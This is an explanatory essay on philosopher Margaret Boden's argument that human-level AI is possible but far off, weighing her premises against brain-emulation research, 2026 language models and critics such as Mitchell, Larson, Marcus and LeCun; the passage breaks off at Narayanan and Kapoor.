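# Margaret Boden's case against near-term artificial general intelligence, and the replies to it

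## Who Margaret Boden was and what the dispute is about

Margaret Boden (1936–2025) was a British philosopher and cognitive scientist who used ideas from computing to study the human mind. She was also a prominent sceptic about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can do all the kinds of thinking a human can. Boden held that AGI is possible in principle but far too difficult to build for anyone to expect it soon. Some philosophers and scientists go further and hold that no machine could ever reach general intelligence. Others, including the heads of several leading AI companies, expect AGI within years.

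### Life and works

Boden first meant to become a psychiatrist. She took degrees in medical sciences and philosophy at Cambridge, taught philosophy at Birmingham for three years and then went to Harvard to study psychology, according to the University of Sussex's *Obituary* (2025). In the Cognitive Science Society's *Remembering Margaret A. Boden*, her colleague Phil Husbands traced her interest in machines to the Festival of Britain in 1951. There the teenage Boden saw the neurophysiologist Grey Walter's mechanical tortoises, small robots that reacted to a light and to one another using simple sensors and a few electronic "neurons". She was also impressed by Walter's attempt to understand living things by building machines with lifelike properties.

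At Harvard she came across *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), by the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram. They described behaviour as a hierarchy of plans, in which a person tests whether a goal is met, acts if it is not, and tests again, much as a program loops until some condition holds. Boden said it was the first book to apply the idea of a program to the whole of psychology, and that it "literally changed my life in five minutes" (quoted in Rosenwald, 2025, *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88*). She wrote her doctoral thesis on the psychologist William McDougall's account of purpose and published it as a book in 1972.

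By then she had been at the University of Sussex for seven years. Steve Torrance, a philosophy student there, remembered a paper she gave in 1968, "Intentionality in Machines", whose title baffled nearly everyone on a campus where computers were rare. In the early 1970s Boden, the computer vision researcher Max Clowes and the philosopher Aaron Sloman started a Cognitive Studies Programme, where philosophers, psychologists, linguists and programmers studied the mind together. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which she advised, describes it as the world's first academic programme in cognitive science. In 1987 the programme grew into the School of Cognitive and Computing Sciences, with Boden as its first dean.

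Boden's *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Man* (1977) was the first overview of AI anywhere, according to *It is "sheer fantasy" to think AI will ever match an intelligent human* (Bealing, 2018). It contained no computer code, and Harvard, MIT and the Open University all set it for their students. *The Creative Mind* (1990) offered a computational account of creativity. *Mind as Machine* (2006), a two-volume history of cognitive science of more than 1,600 pages, contained what she called her life's work. The shorter *AI: Its Nature and Future* (2016), which Oxford University Press reissued two years later as *Artificial Intelligence: A Very Short Introduction*, is the main source for her case against near-term AGI. Boden died in her sleep in Brighton on 18 July 2025, aged 88.

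### A sceptic who believed in the computational mind

Boden thought the computational picture of the mind was broadly right. The philosophers best known for attacking AI, such as Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle in the United States, thought it was mistaken, and their doubts about machines followed from that. Boden debated Searle on British television in 1984, and she spent much of her career explaining how a mechanism could produce the things people most often think it can't, especially creativity. She wrote in a 1990 passage that The Marginalian (2025) reprints that such explanations need not belittle anyone, "for some machines are much less 'mere' than others".

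Her doubts about AGI therefore did not come from a belief that minds lie outside science. If anything, they grew out of her method. Boden saw AI as a useful technology but also as a way to model thought. A researcher writes a theory of some mental process as a program, runs it, and compares the result with what people do. Someone who works like that for fifty years sees many places where the program fails to match people.

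Müller (2008), in *Review of Margaret Boden, 'Mind as Machine'*, admired the book's learning but thought that its computational view of the mind could not unify the field. Müller argued that the only precise notion of computation is Alan Turing's, which covers step-by-step digital procedures. Boden noted that this notion leaves out cybernetics and even some kinds of AI, so she asked for a wider one. But if "computation" covers any mechanical processing of information, nearly everything computes, and the statement that the mind is a computer has very little content. On the narrow reading, Müller thought, the statement is false.

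The objection is fair, and it bears on AGI in a way Müller did not pursue. If "the mind is computational" means only that some mechanism produces thought, an engineer learns almost nothing from it about which mechanism to build or how long that will take. So Boden could accept the thesis and still think AGI was hopelessly far off.

Boden was not an engineer. She told Bealing that she was "completely computer phobic", and Mike Sharples, a former Sussex colleague, recalled an email in which she wrote that she could not comment on "any of the technical stuff". Her expertise was in what minds do, which is a good basis for saying what a machine would have to achieve but a weaker one for predicting how quickly engineers will achieve it.

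### The terms of the argument

Writers differ on what would count as AGI. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined it in its 2018 charter as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Boden's conception included language, creativity and emotion, which she covered in a chapter of her 2016 book. A machine could plausibly meet OpenAI's definition but not hers, so some disagreements about whether AGI is near are about what the term means.

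Superintelligence, which Boden calls artificial superintelligence (ASI), is machine intelligence well beyond the human level. The Singularity is the supposed point at which machines surpass human intelligence and then improve themselves. The argument is that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a better successor, which could do the same, and so on at increasing speed.

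Researchers have tried to build intelligent programs in two main ways. The first is symbolic AI, which Boden often calls GOFAI ("good old-fashioned AI"), where programs reason with explicit rules and symbols written by people. A medical program of this type might contain the rule that a patient with a fever and a stiff neck needs a test for meningitis, and a programmer can see exactly why the program recommended the test. The second is the neural network, which consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. In the most common form of training, a procedure compares the network's output for an example with the correct answer, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a huge number of times. What the network learns is spread across the weights rather than written as rules, and even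 its makers may struggle to put it into words.

A large language model is a very big neural network of this sort. Engineers first train it to predict the next fragment of text in a vast collection of writing. They then train it to answer questions, reason through problems step by step, and take actions such as running programs or using websites. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all such models, dates from 2017, a year after Boden's book came out.

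The last term, virtual machine, is central to Boden's own thinking. She uses it for the information-processing system that a computer or brain runs, as distinct from the hardware. On page 4 of the 2016 book she compares it to an orchestra. The instruments have to obey the laws of physics or there will be no concert, but the audience listens to the music's themes and harmonies and pays no attention to wood, metal and vibrating air. Similarly, a word processor's user deals with words and paragraphs, although an engineer who opened the computer would find neither. Boden insists that virtual machines are still real because they make things happen. She thought of the mind as a set of them, running side by side in the brain.

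If the mind is more like the music than like the violins, then different hardware might in principle produce it, and AGI is possible. But anyone who wants to build a mind has to know which virtual machines it contains and how they work together, and a faster computer does not provide that knowledge.

### AI in 2016 and in 2026

The AI systems Boden could assess in 2016 were narrow. Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could set an alarm or look up the weather but could not follow a conversation for long. IBM's Watson, which a large team had built to play the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, had beaten two of the show's champions in 2011. The London company DeepMind had made a neural network that learned to play dozens of Atari video games from the screen image and the score, but it had to train afresh for each game. CYC, a symbolic system that the American researcher Douglas Lenat began in 1984,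 was an attempt to write down human common sense by hand, one statement at a time. None of these systems could do what the others did. In December 2026 a single large language model, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Google's Gemini 4, can hold a long conversation on almost any subject, write and repair software, and work as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps on its own. Such models often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI systems have proved mathematical conjectures that specialists had failed to prove for decades.

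Boden lived to see the start of this change. In 2018 she told Bealing that the advances up to then were "technical rather than theoretical". Computers had at last become powerful enough to exploit ideas from the 1980s, she said, but many of AI's problems from the 1950s and 1960s remained unsolved. Much of the disagreement since has been about whether more computing power, applied to fairly old ideas, can solve those problems.

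### Three questions that people confuse

Whether AGI is possible, when it will come, and whether it would "really" be intelligent are separate questions, and answering one seldom settles another.

Boden told Bealing that it would not surprise her if no AI system ever became more intelligent across the board than a human, and she called the idea of a machine that could converse richly and subtly with an educated person "sheer fantasy". Read alongside her 2016 book, these remarks make better sense as a very pessimistic forecast than as a claim of impossibility, although they sound like the latter on their own. Something can be possible without being expected soon. A crewed flight to another star, for example, breaks no known law of physics, but nobody expects one this century. Events can also prove Boden's forecast wrong without refuting the philosophy behind it.

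The question about "real" intelligence concerns what happens inside a machine that already performs well. The science writer Philip Ball described the debate in *Sorry Geoffrey Hinton, but AI isn't conscious*, a year after Boden's death. Functionalists hold that a mind depends on how the parts of a system interact and not on what they are made of. Boden's orchestra example also supports this view. The neuroscientist Anil Seth opposes it, arguing that in a brain it may be impossible to separate what the thing does from what it is, because living systems constantly work to keep themselves in existence. Another neuroscientist, Kevin Mitchell, raised a difficulty for Seth: brains and chips differ in countless ways, and nobody has shown which differences matter. Seth was also talking about consciousness, which is not the same as intelligence. Even if he is right, a machine without any inner life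 might still do a lawyer's or a chemist's work, so his argument gives no reason to expect AGI later. Boden discussed whether an AGI would have real intelligence in a chapter of her 2016 book, and left the question open.

In conversation, Boden did not always separate the question of what a program can do from the question of whether it understands. In a 2018 interview for the British Academy, *Thinking intelligently about artificial intelligence*, she discussed the goal David Beckham scored from inside his own half in 1996. She said that no AI system of the time could have seen what was special about it, and she doubted that one could have found the language to describe it. She added that such programs "don't understand any of the language that they use". Anyone can test whether a program writes a good match report by giving it the footage and reading the result, but a good report would not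 settle whether the program understood the game.

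## Boden's argument that human-level AI is possible but far off

Boden made her case in the last chapter of her 2016 book, under the heading "Skepticism Defended" (pages 153–155), and more briefly in an interview with her publisher the same year, Oxford University Press' *On the Singularity, emotions, and computer consciousness*. She did not number her premises, but they run roughly as follows:

1. Nothing in principle stops a machine from equalling human intelligence.
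2. The AI of 2016 was a collection of separate programs, each with a narrow skill.
3. A general system is "orders of magnitude harder" to build than a specialised one (page 50), so success at narrow tasks does not mean that AGI is close.
4. To build a human-level machine, researchers would need a theory of how all the parts of the mind fit together, and they do not have one.
5. More computing power and more data will not supply that theory.
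6. The work would cost more than anyone is likely to pay.
7. Superintelligence requires AGI first.

She concluded that AI probably won't equal human intelligence in practice, and that the Singularity is "nonsense".

### What the premises mean

Boden told Oxford University Press that there is nothing magical about the mind or brain. She said it works on scientific principles, most of them still unknown, which computers could conceivably simulate. She added that if AI could equal human intelligence, it could probably surpass it, so she had no objection in principle to the idea that superintelligence is possible.

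Boden called AI narrow in comparison with what the field's founders had wanted. In the 1950s and 1960s they hoped to build a single system that could see, use language, learn, create and control its movements. Each ability would apply to many sorts of problem, and they would all work together when necessary. By 2016 most researchers had given up this goal for specialised work, which often produced results far beyond what unaided people can do. Boden argued that specialised programs do not add up to a general one. For example, a doctor who hears that a patient can no longer follow a game of chess may suspect a neurological problem, but a chess program and a diagnosis program running side by side cannot make that connection, however good each is.

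Boden's argument depends mainly on its premise about theory. In the Oxford University Press interview she said that nobody could build a truly human-level machine without a complete theory of how human psychology works. A program called MINDER illustrates how much that would involve. It simulates a nursemaid who has to feed several unpredictable babies, watch them and keep them out of ditches. She has only two hands, so her goals conflict. The program distinguishes the goals she must meet at once from those she can ignore or postpone, and schedules her actions accordingly. Boden thought it the best model of an emotion then available, but it covers only certain aspects of anxiety. A theory of the whole mind would also have to cover every other emotion and explain how they all work together with memory, language and perception.

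She expected computers to become much more powerful, but said that AI needs "powerful ideas, not just powerful hardware". One reason, which she discusses in the book's second chapter, is the combinatorial explosion. In many problems, the number of possibilities multiplies at every step. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that examines every line of play ten moves deep, counting each side's moves separately, must examine 35¹⁰ sequences, or nearly 3 quadrillion. A computer a thousand times faster could not look two moves further ahead in the same time, because two more moves multiply the number of sequences by 35², or 1,225. A good method for deciding which lines to ignore helps far more than the extra speed.

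Governments were already spending heavily on simulating brains. Boden thought an artificial mind would cost even more, and she doubted that anyone would ever provide the money.

### Earlier attempts at a general system

A few researchers had continued to pursue the founders' ambition, and Boden goes through their best-known systems on pages 50–56. Two of these systems, SOAR and ACT-R, grew out of psychology and date from the early 1980s.

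Allen Newell, one of AI's founders, developed SOAR with two colleagues. It stores knowledge as if–then rules. Newell and his long-time collaborator Herbert Simon had already shown that a program with only fourteen such rules could solve puzzles like DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit. Some rules set goals, some directed attention to a particular column, and others recognised a false start and went back. Newell believed that all intelligent behaviour had this structure. SOAR can also learn by "chunking". When a series of steps works, it stores the series as a single rule, which it can apply the next time instead of reasoning the problem through again.

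The psychologist John Anderson's ACT-R combines similar rules with a network of facts. It is particularly good at turning knowledge of a fact into knowledge of how to use it. A student may know one of Euclid's theorems, for example, but be unable to use it in a proof. ACT-R learns to apply such a fact by building hundreds of new rules for different circumstances. Anderson's group used it to make mathematics tutors that adapt to the pupil.

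Boden respected both systems but thought their makers had oversimplified the task. The systems modelled a small subset of human abilities, nearly all of them cognitive, and left out motivation and emotion. They also left out parts of cognition, such as the sense of touch.

The other two, CYC and NELL, were meant to have common sense. By 2015 Lenat's hand-built CYC had about 62,000 kinds of relationship for linking its concepts, and millions of links. Boden considered it the leader in common-sense reasoning, but it handled metaphor poorly, had a limited command of language, left out parts of everyday physics and had no vision. NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, gathered its knowledge by reading the web continuously. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell launched it at Carnegie Mellon University in 2010, and within five years it had collected 90 million candidate beliefs, each with a confidence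 level. Its knowledge still did not include the fact that you can pull an object with a string but can't push one.

Boden gave less space to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, which by then attracted most of the attention. She noted on pages 50–51 that its enthusiasts admitted "new paradigms are needed" to combine it with complex reasoning, and she took this as scholarly code for "we haven't got a clue". Physics World's *An artificial threat?* (2016), a review of the book, reports her view that a general system would almost certainly need to combine several existing kinds of AI, and probably new ones as well.

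Her verdict on deep learning has held up worse than anything else in the survey. Most of the faults she found in CYC and NELL were gaps in what they knew or could take in, and the large language models of 2026 have filled many of those gaps. They handle metaphor, accept images and can explain what string is good for. They are also deep learning systems, and they reached this breadth mainly by training on huge collections of text, after thirty years of writing knowledge by hand had failed to produce it. Wider knowledge does not, however, answer her complaint that SOAR and ACT-R lacked motivation and emotion.

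### Copying the brain instead

Engineers might try to copy a brain without having a theory of the mind. In whole-brain emulation, researchers would map every neuron and connection and run the result on a computer. Boden discusses the idea on pages 155–158 because people who expect the Singularity often rely on it. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, for example, predicted computers with the raw processing capacity of a human brain in the 2020s and machines with human intelligence by about 2030. Boden found only the hardware prediction plausible.

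She objected that a map of the neurons does not show what they are computing or, in her terms, which virtual machines they run. Her example was the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists know how its only 302 neurons connect, but she wrote that they could not even say which connections are excitatory, making the next neuron more active, and which are inhibitory, making it less active. She also criticised the European Union's Human Brain Project for copying anatomy and chemistry from the bottom up while neglecting what the parts were for. The project ended in 2023 without a working simulation of a human brain.

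The worm is a good test of her objection because biologists published its first wiring map in 1986 and have had forty years to use it. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured much of what Boden said was missing. They used genetically altered worms whose neurons respond to a beam of light and glow when active. Holding each worm still, they stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds and recorded which others responded. Across 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. They found a reliable effect in 1,310 pairs, and 11% of those effects were inhibitory. The true inhibitory share is probably higher, because the method can detect inhibition only in neurons that are already active. The effects may also pass through several neurons, so the results do not label every connection,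 but her remark about the worm is no longer accurate as it stands.

The same experiment strengthened her broader point. Randi and colleagues simulated the worm's nervous system from its wiring map, using genetic data to estimate which connections were inhibitory, and predicted how each neuron would respond. Pairs with strong predicted responses did tend to respond more strongly, but the fit was so poor that its R², a score on which 1 is perfect, fell below zero, meaning that guessing the average response every time would have been more accurate. The fit remained poor even after the researchers adjusted the strength and sign of every connection to match their measurements. Part of the reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they aren't directly connected to, which a wiring map leaves out. Predictions from the map can also be wrong about whether one neuron excites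 or inhibits another. One type of neuron, AFD, has the molecular machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY but excites it instead, because it sends a second chemical signal.

Simulations of the worm have therefore made slow progress. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenWorm, a volunteer project begun in 2011. Its simulated worm can crawl, but signals run only from the nervous system to the body, so the worm gets no sensory feedback from its own movements. Electrical recordings exist for only a few of the worm's ion channels (the pores that control a neuron's electrical activity), and the programmers have had to estimate other values from different species. A later model, BAAIWorm, reproduces the worm's zigzag movement and some basic use of its senses, but real worms can also learn to avoid a smell they associate with harm.

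Work on fruit flies has had more success but has also caused more confusion. In September 2026 Google and the Janelia research campus released a map of more than 166,000 neurons from an adult male fly, and within days developers were using it to play the video game *Doom*, according to TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system and developers are using it* (2026). The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined such demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of those whose code he could find did not run the whole loop from sensation to movement. The fly that seemed to play the rhythm game *Beat Saber* had learned a single track and made little use of what was on the screen. However, Zanichelli and colleagues report that in more careful work, models based on the fly's wiring correctly predicted how neurons respond and which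 circuits serve feeding and grooming. So a map can reveal quite a lot about what some neurons do, and Boden was too dismissive on this point.

Emulating a mammal's brain is much further off. Researchers have imaged one cubic millimetre of human cortex, less than a millionth of the brain, in enough detail to see the connections between cells. They have fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells they identified. Mapping cost about $16,500 per neuron for the worm and costs about $100 per neuron for a zebrafish larva. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost more than $8 trillion. Processing speed is less of an obstacle, as Boden expected. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that one modern AI chip is fast enough to run a simplified model of a mouse brain, although it has less than a third of the memory needed. They estimate that fewer than 500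 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

None of this quite supports Boden's conclusion. She argued that emulation would probably fail as a way to understand human intelligence, but someone who wants AGI needs only to produce intelligence. Zanichelli and colleagues define an emulation as a model that matches a brain's behaviour by reproducing the causes inside it, down to some chosen level of detail. If such a copy were accurate enough, it would presumably think whether or not anybody knew how. The experiments on worms show that making one would require many measurements that a wiring map does not contain, but not that it would require a theory of the mind. Emulation is therefore an exception to Boden's premise about theory, but it is far too remote to help anyone who expects AGI soon.

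Neuroscientists also disagree about whether AI models that predict the brain's responses will help explain how brains work, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). A group at Stanford University nevertheless plans to collect data for five years and train a "digital twin" of the human brain on it. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes that questions remain about whether this is feasible and what use it would be.

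### A bet without a proof

Boden conceded on page 154 that sceptics like her have no "knock-down argument", especially if they accept, as she did, that AGI is possible in principle. She called their position a hunch, or a bet, and thought a careful look at current AI gave good reason to hold it.

Boden sounded more confident on some occasions than on others. In *Artificial intelligence* (2017), an article for the robotics website Robohub, she wrote that AGI was "still a pipe dream" that might come true one day but not in the foreseeable future. In *Professor Margaret Boden's talk*, the writer Calum Chace reports that she told a Cambridge audience that anyone who expected AGI within a century would be disappointed. The Physics World reviewer of her book took her to mean that the Singularity was "effectively never going to happen in practice". That claim is stronger than page 154 of the book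 supports, but some of her remarks in interviews can be read the same way.

Without a proof, her case rests on an induction from AI's present failures and a claim about what is missing. The induction is not very strong by itself. According to Chace, in Cambridge she listed things that AI could not do and that she was sure it would not do for a very long time. For instance, she said that computer vision could recognise animals' faces only from the front. Several people in the audience objected that Google's and Facebook's systems could already recognise them from any angle. If they were right, that example was already out of date.

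The history of the field gave her better evidence. In her 2018 British Academy interview, Boden counted at least half a dozen waves of widespread hype about AI in fifty years. Anyone who predicted during each wave that it would not produce human-level AI would have been right every time. This record is a good reason to distrust enthusiasts, but it can't show that a particular new method will fail, because someone relying on it alone would predict failure even for a method that was going to succeed.

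Boden's argument depends heavily on the claim that researchers need a theory of the whole mind and lack one. It is hard to dispute that nobody had such a theory in 2016, but much less clear that anybody needs one. A machine with general intelligence must have some internal organisation that makes it intelligent, but it does not follow that its builders must understand that organisation beforehand. Steam engines had been pumping water out of mines for more than a century when Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of a theory of them in 1824, and evolution produced human minds without any theory. Boden's premise is much more convincing if engineers have to design a mind piece by piece, as the makers of SOAR and CYC did, than if they can train one. The goal also matters, because a machine that does most economically valuable work, as in OpenAI's definition of AGI, might not need to resemble human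 psychology very closely.

Even if AGI requires a theory that nobody has yet, we cannot infer from this how long it will take. In 1943 most biologists thought that genes were made of protein, but by 1966 biologists had worked out the whole genetic code. Boden's premises support the view that nobody in 2016 could say when AGI would arrive, but not the much more confident claim "not within a century".

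The step from AGI to the Singularity also has a gap. Superintelligence includes AGI if it means being better than people at everything, but self-improvement could begin without AGI. A system that was far better than people at designing AI, and mediocre at everything else, might help to build its own successor. The Singularity could then start before AGI existed, and might lead to it.

### Which premises can expire

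Boden's description of AI as a set of narrow programs was accurate in 2016 but no longer is. Her prediction about funding is also outdated, because she was thinking mostly of government science programmes, and private companies have since spent far more on AI than those programmes ever received. Someone who repeats these two premises today needs new evidence for them.

No result can clearly refute Boden's premise that a general system is "orders of magnitude harder" than a specialised one, because she did not say how to measure the difference. A sceptic could accept that the models of 2026 are broad and still hold that true generality is orders of magnitude harder than breadth. But that is a new claim, and Boden's observations about the programs of 2016 do not support it.

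The remaining premises are about what minds and intelligence are, so the passing of time does not make them false, and no new product will settle whether a machine could have a mind. The claims that AGI requires a theory of the mind, and that computing power and data cannot replace one, are also meant to hold permanently, but people could refute both by building a machine that met even Boden's demanding conception of AGI without such a theory. Large language models already count against her to some extent, because their makers have produced far more breadth than she expected from deep learning and still have no theory of how a mind fits together. How much they count against her depends on whether they also have the abilities she thought hardest, which are judging what is relevant, being creative, and having motives of their own.

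### Harms that do not depend on AGI

Boden thought people should worry about AI even if the Singularity was a fantasy. Chace reports that she was pleased by the publicity for warnings from Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates, although she thought automation would cause serious problems long before AGI did. Her Cambridge audience had argued with her about what machines could do, but widely agreed with her about unemployment.

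Her article for Robohub covers jobs, privacy, weapons and care. She expected AI to take over routine parts of professional work, leaving many professionals less skilled or without a job, and thought governments might have to consider a universal income. In the British Academy interview, Boden asked who would pay for it if a few companies held more and more of the wealth and did not pay all their taxes. She also doubted that people would necessarily want one, or find a satisfying life without work. She wrote that automated weapons already existed and could eventually select their own targets. The United States and the Soviet Union had shown restraint with nuclear weapons, but she was not sure that every state or armed group would do the same with AI. If a driverless car killed a child, the courts would have to decide whether to blame the manufacturer, the programmers, the designers, the retailer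 or the owner.

Boden was particularly worried about machines as carers or companions for elderly people. She did not object to a robot that fetched food or a system that monitored someone's pulse and alerted a doctor. But she thought that sympathetic phrases from a machine would be "literally meaningless", and that comforting a person with dementia in this way could deprive them of their dignity. She wanted people to keep these jobs, with better pay and more respect. In the same passage she wrote that an AI system would "never" match an appropriate human response, although a few paragraphs earlier she had allowed that AGI might arrive one day. The two statements are compatible only if she meant that a machine's sympathy would be empty however well it chose its words. That objection would apply to artificial carers at any level of ability.

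## Other researchers who think the difficulty is underrated

Several researchers share Boden's view that enthusiasts underrate how hard AGI will be, without calling it impossible. They give different reasons for the difficulty, and some expect much faster progress than she did.

### Why people misjudge the difficulty

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, blames overconfidence on mistaken ideas about intelligence. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) began with the self-driving cars that carmakers and journalists had promised for 2020, which had not arrived. She then described four fallacies that she thought both experts and the public commit.

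One fallacy Mitchell described is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that every impressive program is a step towards AGI. People had said this of the chess computer Deep Blue, of IBM's Watson and of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Mitchell quoted the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, Hubert's brother, who compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Deep Blue and Watson support her point, since nobody built a general system out of either. But GPT-3 led to the much broader models of 2026, so it was at least a step towards breadth.

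People also assume that what they find easy will be easy for a machine. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could match adults on intelligence tests but not one-year-olds at perceiving things and moving about. He thought evolution had made people so good at seeing and moving that they no longer notice the difficulty, and that deliberate reasoning is a thin layer on top of these skills. When DeepMind's researchers called the board game Go one of the most challenging domains, the psychologist Gary Marcus replied that charades was much harder for a machine because it takes acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking. Mitchell's examples of problems that had proved unexpectedly hard were self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions. Five years later, conversational companions are commonplace and driverless taxis work in several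 cities, while household robots are still at an early stage. Moravec's observation has held up better for physical skills than for language.

Mitchell took the name of her third fallacy, "wishful mnemonics", from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. In 1976 McDermott complained that a programmer who labels part of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needs to prove. McDermott said the programmer should call it "G0034" instead and see whether he can still convince anyone that it understands. Mitchell found the same habit in IBM's claim that Watson could "read" medical texts, and in benchmarks that are named after broad abilities, such as reading comprehension, but test only limited forms of them.

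The last fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that understanding documents as people do would probably take trillions of connections, and that "the hardware people" would provide them. Mitchell answered with research on embodied cognition, the theory that thought depends on the body as well as the brain. For instance, people talk about abstract things in physical terms, as when they "grasp" an idea. She also thought that human intelligence is closely tied to emotion, desire and common sense, and she doubted that anyone could separate them. However, this research is about human intelligence and does not establish that every kind of intelligence must work the same way. Boden agreed that emotion is part of intelligence, but she thought both were information processing, a view of the mind that Mitchell questioned.

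In 2021 Mitchell expected AI to keep alternating between booms and "winters", periods of little funding or confidence. No winter has followed so far. Her recent interviews are more about how machines think than about how slowly they improve. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she discussed why AI does not "think" or "reason" as people do, and how researchers could measure its abilities better. In *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (2026), she and Riley talked about a test of AI that both used to like and now have mixed feelings about. She may well be right that machines think differently, but this, like Seth's doubts about conscious machines, gives little reason to expect AGI to arrive later.

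### Guessing at explanations

Erik Larson, who trained as a philosopher and a programmer, argued in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that general intelligence requires abduction, or inference to a plausible explanation, and that nobody knew how to program it.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described abduction roughly like this. We observe a surprising fact, C. If A were true, C would be no surprise. So there is some reason to suspect that A is true. Suppose a car won't start one morning, and the driver remembers that the headlights were dim the night before. She guesses that the battery is flat. Deduction would start from the rule that a car with a flat battery won't start, and the knowledge that this battery is flat, and conclude that the car won't start. Induction would generalise from past cases, predicting that a car that has failed on five frosty mornings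 will probably fail on the next. Only abduction introduces the flat battery as an explanation, and that explanation can be wrong even if her observations are correct.

Dembski (2021) summarised Larson's argument in *Artificial Intelligence: Unseating the Inevitability Narrative*. Almost any fact has a virtually infinite range of possible explanations, and people somehow pick out the few that are relevant. Larson argued that existing programs couldn't make this kind of inference, called abduction, because they used only deduction and induction, and no mixture of the two amounts to it. He compared AI researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a lamp post because the light is better there. Larson concluded that nobody had grounds for calling AGI inevitable, but he didn't conclude that it was impossible. Dembski, a mathematician best known for defending intelligent design, thought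 the case "devastating".

One piece of evidence in the review was already out of date. Dembski wrote that machines did no better than chance on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. By 2019 a language model had scored about 90% on a standard set of them.

Reasoning models are a more serious problem for Larson. These are language models trained, largely by rewarding correct answers, to work through many steps before answering. To repair a faulty program, a reasoning model typically proposes a cause, runs a test, and tries another cause if the result contradicts the first. Proposing the cause is abduction in Peirce's sense. A model could hardly complete a programming job that takes a skilled person a day without finding plausible explanations for unexpected faults. Larson could reply that the model is only reusing explanations people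 have written down for similar faults, but a good mechanic does much the same. If training on examples narrows an endless range of hypotheses to a useful few, then induction can produce abduction, which Larson said it could not.

Larson's argument is stronger where nobody can check a guess quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones. When they asked leading AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. A paper can fail for many reasons besides poor hypotheses, so this result doesn't show that weak abduction was the cause. Still, choosing an idea worth months of work is closer than finding a bug to the kind of reasoning Larson had in mind.

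### Missing models of the world

Marcus has criticised deep learning for many years, and his main complaint about language models is that they lack world models. He defines a world model as a lasting internal record of which things exist, how they are related and what can happen to them, updated as events occur. An ordinary chess program keeps one for chess by storing the position of every piece and updating it after each move. In a June 2025 essay, "Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world", Marcus pointed out that a language model could recite the rules of chess and then make an illegal move. He wants engineers to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, and to build in some basic knowledge of space, time and causes.

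Individual failures like these are weak evidence of a permanent limit, since the next model often avoids them. Today's models can also write and run ordinary programs, so a model could keep track of a chess game by storing the board in a program. Marcus regards such combinations as a vindication, because the program supplies the symbols he said were missing. He has a point, but if he is right, engineers added a missing part of intelligence within a few years of the first chatbots, which doesn't suggest that the rest will take long.

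Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, accepts deep learning but objects to relying on text. In 2025, while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he named four things that interested him more than language models: understanding the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning. He left Meta around the end of that year to found AMI Labs, a company that works on them.

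LeCun supports his view by comparing what a child sees with the text used to train a large language model. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes a second, so the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes. The training text contains roughly as much data and would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read, yet the child understands everyday physics better. But bytes are a poor measure of what anyone learns. Most of what the eye sends at one moment repeats what it sent the moment before, and children who are born blind grow up to reason as well as anyone else.

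He has also argued that language models are bound to go wrong in long answers. A model produces text in small pieces called tokens. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being right, and one of 10,000 tokens has less than one chance in 20,000. The mathematics is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. Reasoning models often correct their earlier mistakes, and agents can test their work as they go. Their success at long programming jobs shows that the assumption is wrong, at least where they can check their results.

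LeCun's alternative is a network that learns from video by predicting what happens next. It predicts a compressed description of the scene rather than every pixel, so it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. In 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, a system of this type trained on more than a million hours of video. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data, though this is still far from a child's understanding of the physical world.

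### Fast invention and slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to take decades to transform society even if the technology improves quickly. They explain why in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

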